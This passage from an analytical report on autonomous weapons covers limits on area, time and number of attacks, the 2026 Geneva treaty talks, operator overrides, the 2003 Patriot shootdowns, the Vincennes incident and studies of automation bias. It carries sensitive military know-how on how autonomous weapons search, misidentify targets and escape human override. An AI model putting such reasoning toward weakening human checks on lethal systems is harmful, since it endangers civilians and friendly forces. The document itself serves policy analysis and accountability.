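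A limit on the number of attacks helps most when a weapon performs worse than it did in testing. If it performs as well as tested, a cap of one attack in the 40-square-kilometre mission would reduce the expected number of wrong attacks only from 0.6 to 0.45, assuming that errors are independent and no real launcher uses up the shot. If the true false alarm rate were instead 10%, the same mission would produce 60 false recognitions. A weapon with enough ammunition could then attack all 60 objects if nothing stopped it, but with the cap it could attack only one. This is the one limit that works regardless of how wrong the estimated false alarm rate is, although a cap of one attack per weapon still allows a hundred weapons to make a hundred attacks.

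Limits on surroundings include keeping the weapon away from towns, using it only on the open sea, and launching it only when friendly aircraft are on the ground. These limits change the number of non-targets per square kilometre, which can matter more than any other factor. In the table, the small area beside a town produces more than three times as many false recognitions as the large area of farmland. Surroundings also matter most for bystanders near a correctly identified target, because a stricter target profile would not protect them.

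### Finishing in time or asking for instructions

The Department of Defense's directive requires the weapon itself to keep to some of these limits. The 2012 edition covered only time, requiring autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements in a time frame that matched the intentions of their commander and operator. A weapon that could not do this had to end the engagement or seek further operator input before continuing. The 2023 edition kept this rule and extended it to the geographic area and other relevant constraints of the environment and the operation.

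A drone limited to thirty minutes and confined to a box on the map must compare its clock and estimated position with these limits throughout the flight. When it reaches either limit, it must break off unless an operator approves an extension. If jamming has cut the radio link, no operator can approve one, so the drone must break off.

The directive requires a weapon to stay within the time and area its commander intends, but it sets no maximum for either. If a commander intends a six-hour search of a whole district, a weapon that keeps to those limits complies.

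This requirement is still hard for some weapons to satisfy. The LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. According to Work, a data link would have solved the problem by letting the weapon request instructions, but it would also have made the weapon more expensive and given an enemy something new to attack.

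Work's seven principles would let such limits replace live supervision in many cases. Under the first three, a human chain of command must govern every use, only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill, and they cannot transfer responsibility for that decision to a machine. The fourth requires anyone who authorises or operates the weapon to have enough information about its performance, the target and the surroundings, including whether non-combatants are present. The fifth allows a weapon to finish the sequence without further oversight if it stays within authorised bounds, including limits on area and time. The sixth treats a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack as enough human judgement, so supervision during the attack is optional. The seventh requires commanders to act on evidence that a weapon is not working as intended, and calls for an investigation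 of every unintended engagement against non-combatants.

Work argues that compulsory supervision would be impractical. The CBU-105's 40 munitions attack within seconds of release, so a force that wanted a person to approve each attack would need 40 operators for one bomb. He adds that such a rule might drive commanders back to unguided weapons, which would do more damage around the target.

This is persuasive for munitions that search a small area for a few seconds, but less so for a drone that searches for hours. Work does not say how wide the bounds may be, so a ten-hour search could satisfy his sixth principle as easily as a ten-second one. He also relies on eight decades of safe and reliable use, but the wide-area weapons in his account contribute almost nothing to that record. The LOCAAS never entered service, and the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which could search for ships by itself,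 never saw combat. Most of the record comes from weapons with narrow limits or a nearby operator, and even one of those, the Patriot, fired on its own side in 2003.

### The acquisition basket

Crews also use limits on time and place to direct missiles at individual targets. Many homing missiles fly most of the way with the seeker off, then switch it on near the target's expected position and attack what they find there. The acquisition basket is the area of ground, sea or sky that the seeker covers when it switches on. Crews of semi-autonomous missiles have to keep other objects out of the basket as far as they can, because the missile may be unable to tell a frigate from a ferry.

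Suppose a crew is about to fire a missile at an enemy frigate. They first check that no other ship is near it, then choose where the missile's seeker will switch on. If the seeker covers 15 degrees to either side, it searches an area about 5.4 kilometres wide at a distance of 10 kilometres and 2.7 kilometres wide at 5. Switching on later keeps more ferries out of that area, but it also makes the missile more likely to miss the frigate, which can travel 4.6 kilometres in five minutes at 30 knots. If the frigate has left the area and a ferry has entered it, the seeker will detect only the ferry.

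The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, dealt differently with a ship that had moved. According to CNAS, if the missile found nothing at the end of its flight, it began searching all the water the ship could have reached at full speed since the launch. For a 30-knot ship and a half-hour flight, that is a circle 28 kilometres in radius, or about 2,400 square kilometres. The check for other ships near the frigate's original position would cover very little of that area, so a ferry 20 kilometres away would have to be protected by a different check or by the missile's own ability to recognise its target.

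### How the limits fail

The older the intelligence, the larger the area a weapon has to search. If a target can move at speed *v* in any direction, then after time *t* it may be anywhere in an area of π(*vt*)². A launcher that leaves its hiding place at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in 79 square kilometres after ten minutes, and anywhere in 314 after twenty. Doubling the age of the intelligence quadruples both the area and the expected number of false recognitions. If the commander keeps the original small area instead, the weapon may search a place that holds only non-targets.

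Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, trace this problem to the fact that an autonomous weapon's surroundings help trigger the attack. People can therefore decide to use force further in advance than with older weapons, and they base the decision on assumptions about conditions at the time of the strike. Boulanin and his colleagues ask states how far in advance, and over how wide an area, the law allows such assessments, but do not answer the question themselves.

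Civilians may move into an area that was empty when the commander chose it, especially during fighting, when people flee along whatever roads are open. If a column of 300 vehicles crosses the 4-square-kilometre area, the expected number of false recognitions rises by 300 × 0.001 = 0.3, from 0.02 to 0.32. The commander could not have predicted the column from a count of normal traffic.

Navigation errors shift the boundary without anyone knowing. A weapon compares the permitted area with its estimated position, so if that estimate is wrong by 500 metres to the east, the weapon searches an area shifted 500 metres from the one the commander approved. If the approved area is a square of 4 square kilometres, a quarter of the search is outside the limits. For a square of 40 square kilometres, the figure is about 8%, so smaller areas are more sensitive to this error. Planners can compensate by leaving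 a margin between the boundary and the nearest village, if they know how large the error may be.

Commanders also face pressure to widen the mission. A loitering munition that finds nothing has used up its fuel, and the launcher it was looking for may fire that night. A commander might reasonably double the search area, and later let the search run long enough for three populations to pass through. Together these changes raise the estimate sixfold, from 0.02 to 0.12, though neither may seem like a new kind of mission. The weapon's design can make a wider search easy. The LOCAAS, for example, could search more than its usual 62 square miles when its targets were close, because it had more fuel left.

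A limit can also fail within seconds. In June 1996, during a naval exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* was meant to fire its Phalanx gun at a target towed by an American A-6 attack aircraft. The gun shot down the aircraft instead, and both crew members ejected and survived. According to published summaries of the investigation, the ship's gunnery officer had ordered fire before the aircraft left the zone in which the gun could engage it.

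The Phalanx classifies objects by their speed and course, so it had little to distinguish the aircraft from the target it was towing. The aircrew's safety depended on the officer waiting until only the target was in the zone, much as a missile crew tries to leave only the chosen ship in the acquisition basket. A longer wait would have protected the aircrew without any change to the gun.

### The Red Cross proposals and the Geneva drafts

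So far, the commander's own side decides how strict the limits are. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to settle some of them. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC asked the UN expert group in Geneva to add two rules to the group's draft.

One proposed limit would prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. Besides the danger to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers, the ICRC sees a risk that such weapons would spread to law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

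The other rule would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change its status while the weapon is in flight. This rule would reduce the harm from out-of-date information, but it would not protect the lorry with the drainpipes, because the weapon misidentifies it as a launcher. It would also forbid some lawful attacks, such as one on a civilian lorry while it is carrying ammunition to the front.

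The expert group's 2023 report called on states to limit target types and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Under the group's more detailed working draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out autonomously. They should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", a phrase that the ICRC treats as an earlier version of its own rule. They should also ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, which would stop it from widening its own search.

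The draft covered most of the limits in this section, but it used "should" and gave no figures. By the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the text no longer mentioned the number of attacks. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted this restored. The ICRC supported them, saying that the number gave useful and concrete guidance on the scale of an operation.

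Delegates also disagreed about how firm the measures should be. Bangladesh objected that phrases such as "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional. The ICRC pointed out to those who wanted looser wording that the text required little, since it set no maximum area or time and reflected what armed forces already did with existing weapons. Canada replied that the right measures depend on the circumstances and that states should not have to apply every measure every time.

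Singapore and Israel were instead concerned that the text might imply constant human control. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds and nobody could meaningfully intervene. Israel said that people can also exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the planning of the mission. The ICRC did not dispute this. It said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which does not necessarily mean controlling the weapon directly. Both sides therefore accepted that limits set in advance can partly substitute for supervision, but they disagreed about whether a treaty should make those limits compulsory.

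### What the expert group adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the document is not binding and contains a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, later listed its main contents for delegates preparing the Review Conference: a definition, a requirement of control and human judgement with measures for exercising it, steps to reduce risk over a weapon's whole life, and provisions on responsibility (transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

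The adopted definition covers any combination of weapons and technology that can find, choose and attack a target, with deadly results, without an operator intervening. A weapon limited to one type of target still meets this definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said before the adoption that a weapon still counts if people set a category of targets and the weapon selects which objects in it to attack. A "specific group of targets" is different because the people planning the attack have identified that group themselves, for example as one particular formation. The US directive draws a similar line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

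In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), legal scholar Sari warns that the definition leaves the boundaries of a weapon system unclear. Earlier drafts required the weapon and its other components to be functionally integrated, whereas the adopted text requires only that they operate together. In a network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may check it, and any of several launchers may fire, in combinations that change from one attack to the next. The chair said that the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts it. The uncertainty also affects limits on use, because if a treaty allowed each weapon five attacks within one area, states would need to know whether a network of twenty drones was one weapon or twenty.

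Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes that weakened the text in the final week of the talks. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered international law as a whole.

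Dropping the reliability requirement matters for limits on use, because a commander can estimate a mission's risk only if the false alarm rate is known and holds in practice. The ICRC had asked states to keep the requirement. Human Rights Watch still considered the adopted text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

Russia, the United States and Turkey are among the states that oppose a treaty. Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies in full, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that these weapons can reduce harm in war. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose the form. The United States prefers national guidelines to binding international rules and, according to Reuters, sought flexibility in the text on human judgement. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements created no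 new obligations and would not become the basis for a binding instrument. It also wanted to protect its freedom to do research and industrial work, and to keep source code and training data private.

Austria drew the opposite conclusion from the same report. It complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and argued that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining issues. It also warned that if countries each followed their own approach, their differing interpretations could undermine the law.

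### The Review Conference of November 2026

The decision passed to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva for five days in November. Support for a treaty had grown by then. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, and halfway through the conference the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots announced that 98 states backed binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

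Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, but the proposal failed. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relaying a Reuters report, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. According to the Turkish broadcaster Anews, the conference instead gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so states settled on "develop", the newspaper Yeni Şafak reports.

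The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed the chance to begin negotiating one immediately, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Both views fit the mandate's terms. The experts now have to develop an instrument, whereas under their previous mandate they had to develop only a set of elements. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can still prevent the result from becoming binding.

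## Stopping a wrong attack

Suppose the earlier safeguards have all failed. The loitering munition over the farmland is within its permitted area and time, its camera has found the lorry full of drainpipes, and its software has scored the lorry above the threshold for a rocket launcher. The munition turns towards the lorry. An operator may still call off the attack, or the munition may break it off by itself. Some munitions can also destroy themselves or become inert.

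| Means | What triggers it | How long it takes | What disables it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator override | A person notices the error and sends a command | Seconds to minutes | Jamming, delay, inattention, too many attacks at once, misplaced trust |
| Automatic abort | A check on board fails, for example because the match score drops | A fraction of a second, plus the time to steer away | The same error that made the weapon select the object |
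| Self-destruction | A timer, a set height or a command | Usually seconds to minutes after the search ends | A faulty fuze or a dead power supply |
| Self-deactivation | A battery or other essential part runs down | Minutes to days, depending on the design | A part that lasts longer than intended |

Self-destruction and self-deactivation mainly protect people who come across a munition that found no target or failed to explode. They do little to protect the lorry driver, because a working munition hits the lorry before either mechanism takes effect, unless someone can order it to destroy itself in the air.

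### The race to override

An override works only if

notice + diagnose + decide + act + delays in the link and the weapon < time to impact.

The times in this example are assumed. The munition is 2 kilometres from the lorry and flies at 50 metres a second, so it will hit in 40 seconds. The operator takes 8 seconds to notice the attack, 15 to work out that the object may be a lorry, 5 to decide and 2 to send the command. The munition then needs 3 seconds to turn away, so stopping the attack takes 33 seconds in total.

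| Situation | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One attack, good link | 33 seconds | Stopped with 7 seconds to spare |
| Picture and command each delayed by 4 seconds | 41 seconds | 1 second too late |
| Operator looking at another screen for the first 15 seconds | 48 seconds | 8 seconds too late |
| Three attacks at once, handled in turn | 33, 55 and 77 seconds | Only the first stopped |
| Link jammed | No command arrives | None stopped |

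Even in the first case, some overrides could come too late, because an operator's response time varies. If the operator's total time were normally distributed with a mean of 33 seconds and a standard deviation of 8 seconds, about one override in five would come too late.

Diagnosis is probably the hardest step to speed up. The munition's camera is too coarse to show the drainpipes until the munition is about 250 metres from the lorry, 5 seconds before impact. To stop the attack in time, the operator would have to know something the camera does not show, such as that a builders' merchant uses this road.

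Designers can give the operator more time by making the munition circle for half a minute after it signals that it has found a target, though a real launcher may fire or drive off meanwhile. They can also provide a single command that calls off every attack. That would spare all three lorries in the table, but also any real launchers under attack then.

Designers have to choose in advance what the weapon will do if its link is jammed. If it carries on, operators can no longer override it, but if it breaks off, the enemy can defeat every attack by jamming. The Pentagon's directive settles part of this for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, which must not select new targets when communications fail.

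Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the idea of "control" assumes a kind of micromanagement that breaks down as each soldier becomes responsible for more robots. They would rather have commanders set the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, then leave the execution to the machine, as many armies already do with junior officers. This suits a force with poor communications. But protecting non-targets then depends again on decisions made before launch, and the lorry is in danger because the people who made those decisions did not foresee it.

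### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects, its software classifies them, and its crew watch the results on screens. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless someone stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had orders to shoot down ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but they had no general task of engaging aircraft. They fired at all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended and probably destroyed them all. American units also shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of the eleven attacks were wrong.

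The first was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, gives the best account. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft are meant to answer automatically. They received no answer and fired, killing both airmen.

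The inquiry found no single cause. The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because engineers had based them on the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the types Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery could send encrypted queries but did not have the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.

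The crew also knew little about the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had known more about the airspace.

The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but not to identify false alarms. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction, but that period includes more than the decision to fire.

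American investigators put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure and found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British inquiry, however, listed those rules among the causes because they did not prevent a crew from engaging a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified.

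After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that units kept the system in automatic mode but switched their launchers to standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready again. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s.

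About ten days later, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) explains that Patriot radars standing close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning that they should prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires if it has a target, so the first available one fired. Its missile flew to where the ballistic missile should have been, switched on its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

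According to Central Command's summary, reported by The Washington Post (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew they had engaged an aircraft. On his account, they fired at a false track, and the F/A-18 happened to be near the point where the seeker switched on. Better identification might have saved the aircraft if operators had misread it, but if they were firing at a false missile track, a friendly transponder would not have shown them that the track was false.

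An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the evidence that the board later found sufficient had reached the officer within seconds, during an apparent missile attack. The standby rule had made the events harder to follow. It added a human step before the launch, but it also meant that an order that sounded like preparation had the effect of an order to fire.

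### Why the Patriot crews did not catch the errors

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, named three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board could not explain why nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, did not suit a war in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and the enemy fired nine relevant missiles.

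The board estimated that there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, which is the clearest real example of the base-rate problem in this field. Two wrong shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is a low false alarm rate, about one in 20,000, but they made up 18% of the engagements because there were so few real targets. The board also estimated that the Patriots, with around 60 batteries in the field, could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault was likely to appear.

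*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an earlier review for the Army, traced the crews' trust in the machine to decisions made long before the war. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified objects. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and operator training did not include the warnings about it. After the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, the Army taught crews to trust the system without question. Training consisted largely of "rote drills", and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

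Hawley had warned of much of this in an unpublished paper in 1992. His main point is that automation leaves people with a harder job than the one it takes away. They must stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, then understand a rare and confusing event in seconds. The general who commissioned his review described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

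The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with better displays and training. Hawley supported that recommendation, but by 2017 he thought it might be unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He reported that the Army had added false classifications to its training but had not lengthened the training much, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

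Ding traces the cause back to the system's development. The Army and its contractor, Raytheon, had operators try the system only when its design was nearly complete, which was too late to change the basic concept. This explains why known faults survived. It is weaker as a general theory of accidents, because Ding examines three accidents that followed this kind of development but no weapon that was developed the same way and had no accident. His example of a better process is the development of a tool for scheduling evacuation flights from Kabul in 2021, where a mistake would have had very different consequences.

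After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred the Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved. This was the bluntest measure taken and the most effective. There were no further Patriot launches in that phase of the war. There were also no more Iraqi missiles to stop, which was lucky because approval would often have taken longer than a ballistic missile's flight.

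### The airliner over the Gulf

People who make the final decision can still attack the wrong aircraft, even when the machine's data are correct. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system combined a long-range radar with computers that tracked aircraft and controlled weapons. It could not identify an aircraft's type, so the crew did, and they mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

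The cruiser was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time. The airliner had taken off from an airfield that Iran's air force also used and was flying towards the ship. It did not answer the cruiser's radio warnings. The captain had less than five minutes to decide, according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

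The captain received two pieces of wrong information. A crew member had picked up an IFF signal associated with Iranian F-14s, possibly because his equipment was still pointed at the airfield and received a reply from another aircraft there. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the control room disputed the F-14 label. Then, in the last half-minute before the captain's decision, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. It was actually climbing, and Aegis had recorded its altitude correctly.

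The chairman thought that neither error had probably changed the outcome. Even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. He concluded that the captain had acted reasonably and that Iran bore the main responsibility. The US military was judging its own officer, but the argument about timing deserves some weight. With a single correct reading, the captain would still have had most of his other reasons for suspicion.

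The chairman also recommended showing on the main display whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Ding recounts that Matt Jaffe, an engineer, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s, while Aegis was in development. Without it, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments in their heads or on paper during a battle. Ding also describes a reconstruction in which the computer gave the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to an American aircraft that was landing far away. A crew member who asked about the old number would have heard that the aircraft was descending.

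Early investigators suspected "scenario fulfilment", in which people expecting an attack interpret whatever they see as part of one. Later researchers put more weight on information overload and awkward displays. The explanations are compatible, since a crew expecting an attack has less reason to question a confusing number on a display.

The *Vincennes* and Patriot cases went wrong at different steps. The *Vincennes* crew misclassified an aircraft that Aegis had measured correctly, while the Patriot systems made the wrong classifications themselves and their operators did not correct them. An operator can stop a wrong attack only with a source of information that isn't affected by the same error, and with time to use it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no such source. The *Vincennes* crew had the correct measurements on their screens but could not use them quickly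 enough.

### How readily people follow a machine's advice

Patriot crews had instructions to trust their machine, but people also defer to machines without being told to. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues had volunteers play the operator of an armed drone. The volunteers briefly saw a series of images of possible targets, each marked enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the volunteer had to say whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the volunteer could change the answer before choosing whether to fire.

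The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed with the volunteers, they reversed their answers in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected from guessing. The result shows that an uncertain person may discard a good judgement because of random advice. It does not predict how often a real crew would do this, because the researchers made the task hard on purpose and the volunteers were not trained soldiers.

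Experience may change this, though not steadily. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or from AI. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore leave a new operator more trusting than before, which fits Hawley's complaint about shallow training.

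### Measuring what the operator adds

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) offer a way to estimate how much an operator contributes to the outcome, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They treat the operator as contributing nothing if an observer can predict the operator's action from the software's classification, and they count any remaining uncertainty about that action as the operator's contribution.

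For a weapon whose operator has the last word, the formula is

responsibility = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*),

where *X* is the operator's choice to attack or not, *Y* is the software's classification, *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the choice, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty left once the classification is known. The result runs from 0, for an operator who always follows the software, to 1, for one whose choices have no connection with it.

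Suppose the software labels half of all objects as targets, and the operator departs from either label equally often. An operator who departs from the label in 10% of cases scores 0.47, while one who does so in 1% of cases scores 0.08.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to weapons by assuming that the operator and the software each observe a different feature of an object, that both want the same result, and that the operator knows how good the software is. A sensible operator should then defer to software that is much better at the task. Douer and Meyer find that the human share is often low even when people perform major functions, and they call general policies of keeping a human in the loop misleading.

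The responsibility score measures how independently the operator acts from the software. An operator who ignored the software and tossed a coin for every object would score 1. An operator who followed it in 99 cases out of 100, but whose one veto always saved a bus, would score 0.08. The score therefore doesn't show whether the operator is useful or the system is safe.

The model also leaves out time. It treats an operator who must approve each attack as equivalent to one who must cancel it, because both can decide either way. But in the override example, if the operator is 10 seconds late, the lorry is still intact if the attack needed approval and destroyed if it went ahead unless cancelled.

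### From approving attacks to monitoring them

That difference is central to the Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg News reviewed. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also predicts that AI will shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it.

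Both changes would make an override harder. Instead of starting attacks, the operator would have to catch wrong ones, a task Hawley thinks people perform badly, and would have less time to do it. The document addresses some of the danger. It warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting cautions that automation cannot replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for attacks whatever tools they use.

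The Pentagon replied that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. This reply describes present practice, so it does not contradict guidance about the future. But it is difficult to apply to older automated defences, because a Patriot in automatic mode can select and fire at a missile unless someone stops it. The risk to nearby aircraft is the same whether or not the Pentagon counts the Patriot's software as "AI". The Joint Staff separately said that the main updates were the new chapter on AI and a stronger focus on reducing civilian harm, and that they resulted from a review over several years.

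### When nobody can intervene

An automatic abort can use information that arrives too late for an operator to act on. At 250 metres from the lorry, the munition has 5 seconds left. If its software rechecks the target in a fraction of a second and the munition needs 3 seconds to turn away, it can still avoid the lorry. The Tornado inquiry's finding about reclassification suggests that later readings can correct an early mistake.

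Aborting an attack after a closer look works only if the software can then tell a real target from a false one. If its target profile treats any row of tubes as a launcher, it will match a load of drainpipes with higher confidence at 250 metres than at a kilometre. Designers can make the weapon abort more readily, but it will then abandon more attacks on real launchers, just as a stricter threshold at the start would make it reject more of them. The weapon also needs a safe place to come down after aborting, because a munition that turns away from a lorry in a village could fall on a house.

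If a munition finds nothing to attack, the danger is that it lies on the ground and explodes later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty, bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, largely because so many of them fail to explode and kill civilians afterwards. Its definition leaves out some sensor-fuzed weapons, whose submunitions find vehicles by heat and shape. To qualify, a weapon must meet all of these conditions:

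- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each can detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The last two conditions back each other up. Self-destruction should remove the explosive, and if it fails, a dead battery should leave the fuze unable to fire. But a submunition with a dead battery still contains explosive that someone has to clear. A battery that fails too early can also prevent an electronic self-destruction mechanism from working.

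The treaty sets no maximum failure rate for these weapons, and failure rates in war have sometimes been higher than manufacturers' figures. Israel's M85 bomblets had a self-destruction mechanism, and testing suggested that around 1% would fail. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, researchers who examined strike sites estimated a failure rate closer to 10%. The M85 had no target sensor and would not have qualified for the exception, so its failure rate is evidence about self-destruction claims in general.

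The dispute over sensor-fuzed weapons centres on the American CBU-105. Its manufacturer claimed that fewer than 1% of its submunitions would remain as unexploded hazards. In 2015, Human Rights Watch reported finding submunitions that had malfunctioned in Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition had used the bomb. These finds show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often, because nobody knows how many submunitions worked at the same sites.

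The CBU-105 carries 40 submunitions, so it is outside the exception anyway. Supporters of the exception point to artillery shells such as the German SMArt 155, which carries two. The small number limits the harm even if the reliability claims are wrong. At a failure rate of 10%, a bomb with 40 submunitions leaves an average of four duds, while a shell with two leaves an average of one dud for every five shells fired.

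The five conditions do not require the single object to be the correct target, so a submunition that detects and destroys a bus and leaves nothing on the ground meets all of them.

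## Decoys, deception and unfamiliar surroundings

The estimates for the farmland mission assumed that the munition would misidentify vehicles in war as often as it did in trials, but it may do so much more often. The fields may not look like the pictures that engineers used for training and testing, or the enemy may deliberately change what the sensors pick up. The munition can also make mistakes while working exactly as its programmers intended, if it encounters a case they didn't foresee.

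These causes overlap but need different remedies. More training images help with an unfamiliar landscape. They help less against an enemy who looks for whatever the images left out, and very little if the enemy's troops are riding in an ordinary bus.

### Measured losses in unfamiliar conditions

*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons and related systems, describes recognition software as brittle, meaning that it can fail on tasks only slightly different from those in its training. A change of distance can be enough. For *YOLOatr* (2025), Safdar, Akram and colleagues trained software on thermal video of two military and two civilian vehicles, filmed in a desert from 1 to 2.5 kilometres away. The software scored 99.6% at those distances but 37.7% at 3 kilometres on mean average precision, a measure that rewards finding targets and making few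 wrong detections.

For non-targets, the more useful figure is how often a label was correct.

| Label | Correct at 1 to 2.5 km | Correct at 3 km |
|---|---|---|
| T-72 tank | 99.6% | 69.9% |
| Sport utility vehicle | 99.6% | 56.2% |
| Pickup | 100% | 27.8% |

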